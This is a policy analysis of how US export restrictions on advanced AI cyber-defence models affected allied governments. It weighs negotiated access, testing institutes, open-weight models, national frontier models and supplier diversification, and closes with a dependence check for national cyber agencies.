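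The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have active access. The two sides had not finished when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, lists ENISA among the participants that lost access after the order. Since ENISA had no working access in early June, it probably lost access it had been promised but was not yet using.

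The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, and several companies told Bloomberg that they still had it. Only Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed this officially. Both are American, so their statements do not show how many foreign partners kept the model. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access through Glasswing.

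Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June, access to Mythos 5 returned only for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, DW reports. Even after Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, only approved US organisations could use the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Foreign defenders therefore went without Mythos 5 for much longer than the 18 days the controls formally lasted.

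The Commission said within two days that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports. French President Emmanuel Macron called the restrictions a "bad thing" and the American reaction in some ways "strictly nationalist", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not now "build out and diversify".

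French politicians went furthest. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June that France would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral AI, a Paris start-up. Kim (2026) adds in *Mythos Export Controls?*, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French supplier to replace the American company Palantir. Three presidential candidates, Gabriel Attal, Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Bruno Retailleau, also called for independence or warned of American control. Candidates' speeches are weak evidence of what France will pay for, so Lecornu's purchasing decisions matter more.

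In Asia, the shutdown revived the debate about "sovereign AI", meaning models and infrastructure that a country develops and controls itself. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) describes the shutdown as a stark warning in India. Asia Tech Review's *Anthropic puts sovereign AI on Asia's agenda* notes that sovereign AI differs greatly between China, India, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia.

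Some users in Asia lost access for an unrelated reason. According to heise online, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off their Hong Kong staff's access, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic's licence with Goldman prohibits use in Greater China. An organisation that plans only for government orders could miss a restriction in its own contract.

### The main options

| Option | Supporters include | Rough time needed | Main cost |
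|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access for allies | France, the European Commission | Months | Diplomatic effort and secure facilities |
| National testing institute | Britain, Germany, Australia | Months to open, years to build a reputation | Specialists' salaries |
| Open-weight models run at home | Advocates of open-source AI, including France's AI and Digital Council | Weeks | Hardware and skilled staff |
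| National or European frontier model | The same council, and several French politicians | Years | Possibly tens of billions of dollars |
| Several suppliers | Canada's prime minister, some AI companies | Months | Duplicate contracts, testing and training |

### Negotiated access for allies

At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, Macron led talks with other leaders and technology executives about giving allies access through "trusted partners". Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he planned to push for European access to the leading models. The governments disclosed few details of the scheme, and the American framework in August did not publicly settle the question of allies' access.

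ENISA's case gives an idea of what negotiation can achieve. On 10 September, 101 days after Bloomberg reported Anthropic's offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA may use the model only for defence, and it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. It already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had also provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

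The EU is trying to make the next negotiation easier. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are drawing up a blueprint for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, which should be ready by the end of 2026 and is being built with help from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. ENISA was held up in June by the question of where a foreign agency can safely use a restricted model, and such a platform could help resolve it.

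The Commission also hoped that its legal powers would help. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, its spokesman said in the spring that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once the EU's AI Office could enforce the AI Act in August. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance. The Commission could use this power to examine Mythos, but it would not oblige Anthropic to let ENISA use the model to search European networks for flaws.

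Negotiating access costs far less than building a model, but it gives a country little assurance that the access will last. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach to controlling these models volatile. The Biden administration introduced an earlier scheme for allies, tiered rules for advanced AI chips, in early 2025, and the Trump administration scrapped it that May.

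Allies could ask the United States for terms that are easier to keep than a promise of permanent access, such as notice before a restriction except in an emergency, and access to the previous model while officials investigate the new one. Companies that still had Mythos Preview in June could continue working, even though they had lost its successor.

### A testing institute that developers want to work with

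A testing institute mainly gives a government an early look at new models. Developers have reasons to cooperate with a good institute, because its staff may find dangerous behaviour that the developers missed and customers may trust its results more than the developers' own. AISI has built a reputation as a good institute. The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

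Even AISI can lose access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, though comparable American organisations received the model. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The developer gave no public reason for its decision, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

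Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, responded that a British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see foreign institutes' early access to models as an attempt to govern American technology. The British government pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. OpenAI also let AISI test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so AISI's lack of access to the Mythos model did not start a general withdrawal of early access.

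The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain. Such a law would work less well for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could offer only to American partners.

Germany decided on 8 June, four days before the American order, to set up its own AI safety institute, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues explain in a legal analysis. People there were already debating whether attackers could use Mythos against the financial system. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said the government had modelled the institute on Britain's, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

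The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). It was able to start within 12 weeks because it is initially a "virtual" organisation within two existing agencies. According to Invest in Berlin, the city's business agency, the Federal Office for Information Security handles cyber risks and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly. Hiring experts will probably take longer. The Decoder reports that Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants the institute to pay salaries outside the standard scales so that it can test models on equal terms with their developers.

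Germany has not yet settled what happens when its AI security institute finds a serious danger. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, asks which authority could demand that a company fix it and when officials should tell the public. He also warns that when access is voluntary, an institute that criticises a developer too strongly may not get the next model. The institute could protect itself by agreeing on publication rules with each developer before testing starts, so that neither side has to negotiate over an embarrassing result.

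Institutes can reduce their costs by sharing work. Britain and Germany have agreed to cooperate on research, testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Britain and Australia agreed in May that their institutes would share information on the capabilities of frontier models, the UK government announced. An institute without early access to models could learn from one that has it, if developers allow the sharing. But if several institutes relied on AISI's access and AISI lost it, they would all lose their source of information at once.

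### Open-weight models run at home

A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government does. It can also run the model on its own computers, so confidential code and details of unpatched flaws never leave the country. Fortune describes open models as a possible alternative for governments that want sovereign AI.

Switching to an open-weight model has become a much better option since June, when the best one available was roughly GLM-5.2, which was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now caught up with Mythos 5 on some of AISI's ranges, so a country that lost access to Mythos 5 could replace much more of its capability, though GPT-6 Astra would be harder to replace.

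A national agency can afford to run such a model, but it also needs suitable hardware, staff who can connect the model to security tools, and its own controls on who uses it. These preparations take longer than the download, so the agency should make them while it still has access to the better model.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, which worries some governments. An agency can reduce the risk of using one by running it without an internet connection and checking its suggested patches before applying them. Moonshot or Z.ai could still stop publishing the weights of new models. The agency would keep the model it had, but that model would fall further behind newer ones each month.

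### A national or European frontier model

A frontier model built and run at home could provide all four things that dependent countries lack. The home government could test it early, choose its users and keep it running during a dispute with Washington. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argues that the "kill switch" is no longer hypothetical. The council wants Europe to build its own computing power, attract engineers from abroad, create a larger market for European products and do its own frontier research.

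The EU has one major homegrown competitor in frontier models, Mistral, according to an expert quoted by Al Jazeera. The Canadian model developer Cohere has reported strong foreign interest since the restrictions, according to Kim. Both companies stand to gain from the argument for independence, so a government should look at test results before buying their models for cyber defence.

Cost is the main objection to a country building its own model. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) writes that even countries willing to spend tens of billions of dollars would face daunting odds against the largest technology companies. Ito, a former Japanese diplomat and co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, adds that leads in AI can vanish within months. A government could therefore pay for a model that matches today's best and find it outdated by the time training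 ends.

Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, is sceptical for another reason, arguing that Europe has plenty of strategies and plans but lacks technological results. A European model would probably also need American chips. A country using it would no longer risk losing its model overnight, but over time it might be unable to train a successor. This would be an improvement, but the country would still depend on foreign suppliers.

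### Contracts with several suppliers

Ito would rather see countries use many models and switch between them, just as they diversify their energy supplies. He argues that this also deters coercion, because cutting off one model achieves little if the user can turn to another. He wants governments to evaluate models themselves, since they otherwise have to rely on foreign companies to tell them which substitutes are good enough.

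How much a second supplier protects a country depends on where both suppliers are based. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 3 percent chance that Washington cuts off foreign users from all American models, and a separate 2 percent chance that any given supplier fails for its own reasons. If both suppliers are American, the second protects against the failure of the first but not against a cutoff, which would apply to both.

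| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One American | 4.9% |
| Two American | 3.0% |
| Two American and one independent supplier with a 5% risk | 0.15% |

A second American supplier protects an agency well against a bankruptcy or a contract dispute, but not at all against an order that covers both companies. An open-weight model running on the agency's own computers could serve as an independent backup, and its risks would come mostly from faulty hardware or missing staff.

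A second contract also helps only if the agency has practised using the second model. A prompt or tool that works with Claude may work badly with a GPT model, and each supplier's vetting can take weeks. The agency would therefore have to complete the vetting in advance and use the second model for some real work.

### The case against independence as a goal

A stronger model that is occasionally unavailable may protect a country better than a weaker one that is always available. Suppose a foreign model would find 100 serious flaws in a country's government software in a year, and a domestic model would find 60. If the foreign model is unavailable for 18 days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was, it still finds about 95. If it is unavailable for 93 days, it finds about 75. Its total falls to 60 only if the interruption lasts 146 days.

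Money is also limited, and the country still has to repair the flaws a model finds. Ito's tens of billions of dollars would pay for the £60 million first phase of Britain's Cyber Shield more than a hundred times over. The same money could replace old hospital equipment, pay volunteer maintainers or hire engineers for small water companies. Mythos Preview has already found far more flaws in open-source software than have been fixed, so another such model would add to the backlog unless somebody also paid for repairs.

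Supporters of independence can reply that a foreign government is most likely to cut off access during a political dispute or a security crisis, which may be when the country is under attack. Eighteen days without a model would then do much more damage than one would expect from the yearly average. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that these tools help defenders only if access is reliable and uninterrupted.

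They can also say that schools, courts and companies could use a national model for many purposes besides cyber defence, and that the engineers who built it would be better able to judge foreign models. A country with an alternative is also in a stronger position to negotiate, even if it rarely uses the alternative.

These are good reasons to have a fallback, but it does not have to be a national frontier model. If the agency in the example kept an open-weight model that found flaws at the same rate as the home-built model, and switched to it during the 93-day interruption, it would find about 90 flaws over the year. That is more than it would find with either model alone, and this approach costs far less than training a new model. For cyber defence over the next year or two, borrowed access with a tested fallback looks like the better investment. A government can still argue for a national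 model on the grounds of its economy or political autonomy.

### Dependence in the other direction

American developers need foreign customers, which gives allies some bargaining power, particularly if they negotiate together. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid wrote that a lasting restriction would not be great news for American technology firms. A developer that loses its reputation for reliable service may lose allies' business to a competitor.

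American companies also rely on foreign models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

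Unlike a European agency using Mythos, an American company such as Airbnb can keep using a Chinese model it has already downloaded, because Beijing cannot switch it off. Beijing could still affect whether Airbnb gets the next version. The more immediate threat to such users may come from Washington, since the chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models, which allied countries could use too. Those countries would then have less need to choose between Chinese models they can keep and American models they might lose access to.

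### A check for a national agency

A national cyber agency can find out how dependent it is on its main model by working out what would happen if access stopped tonight. It should list every task that uses the model, including those where a contractor or another company's product uses it in the background, then name a replacement for each task and measure how much worse the replacement is.

| Task that would stop | Possible replacement | How to measure the loss |
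|---|---|---|
| Searching government software for flaws | An open-weight model on the agency's computers | Share of known flaws it finds again |
| Confirming and ranking reported flaws | Staff with a second supplier's model | Reports handled per day, and errors |
| Investigating a break-in | An open-weight model with access to saved logs | Time to reconstruct a past incident |
| Checking proposed patches | Existing software tests and human reviewers | Faulty patches missed in a trial |
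| Testing the restricted model itself | Results from a partner institute | Questions those results leave unanswered |

To measure the first loss, the agency could take 50 flaws that its main model has found and have the substitute search the same code as it was before the repairs. If the substitute finds 30, its success rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 percent. The agency should use unpublished flaws, because published ones may be in the substitute's training data. It should also test the substitute on some fresh code, since a test based only on the main model's findings doesn't count flaws that the main model missed.

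The agency should then switch off its main model for a working day without warning the teams that use it. The drill may show that the substitute works but only one employee knows how to start it, or that the list of unrepaired flaws is stored in the account that has just been closed. The agency can fix the first problem by training more staff and the second by keeping its own secure copy of every finding.
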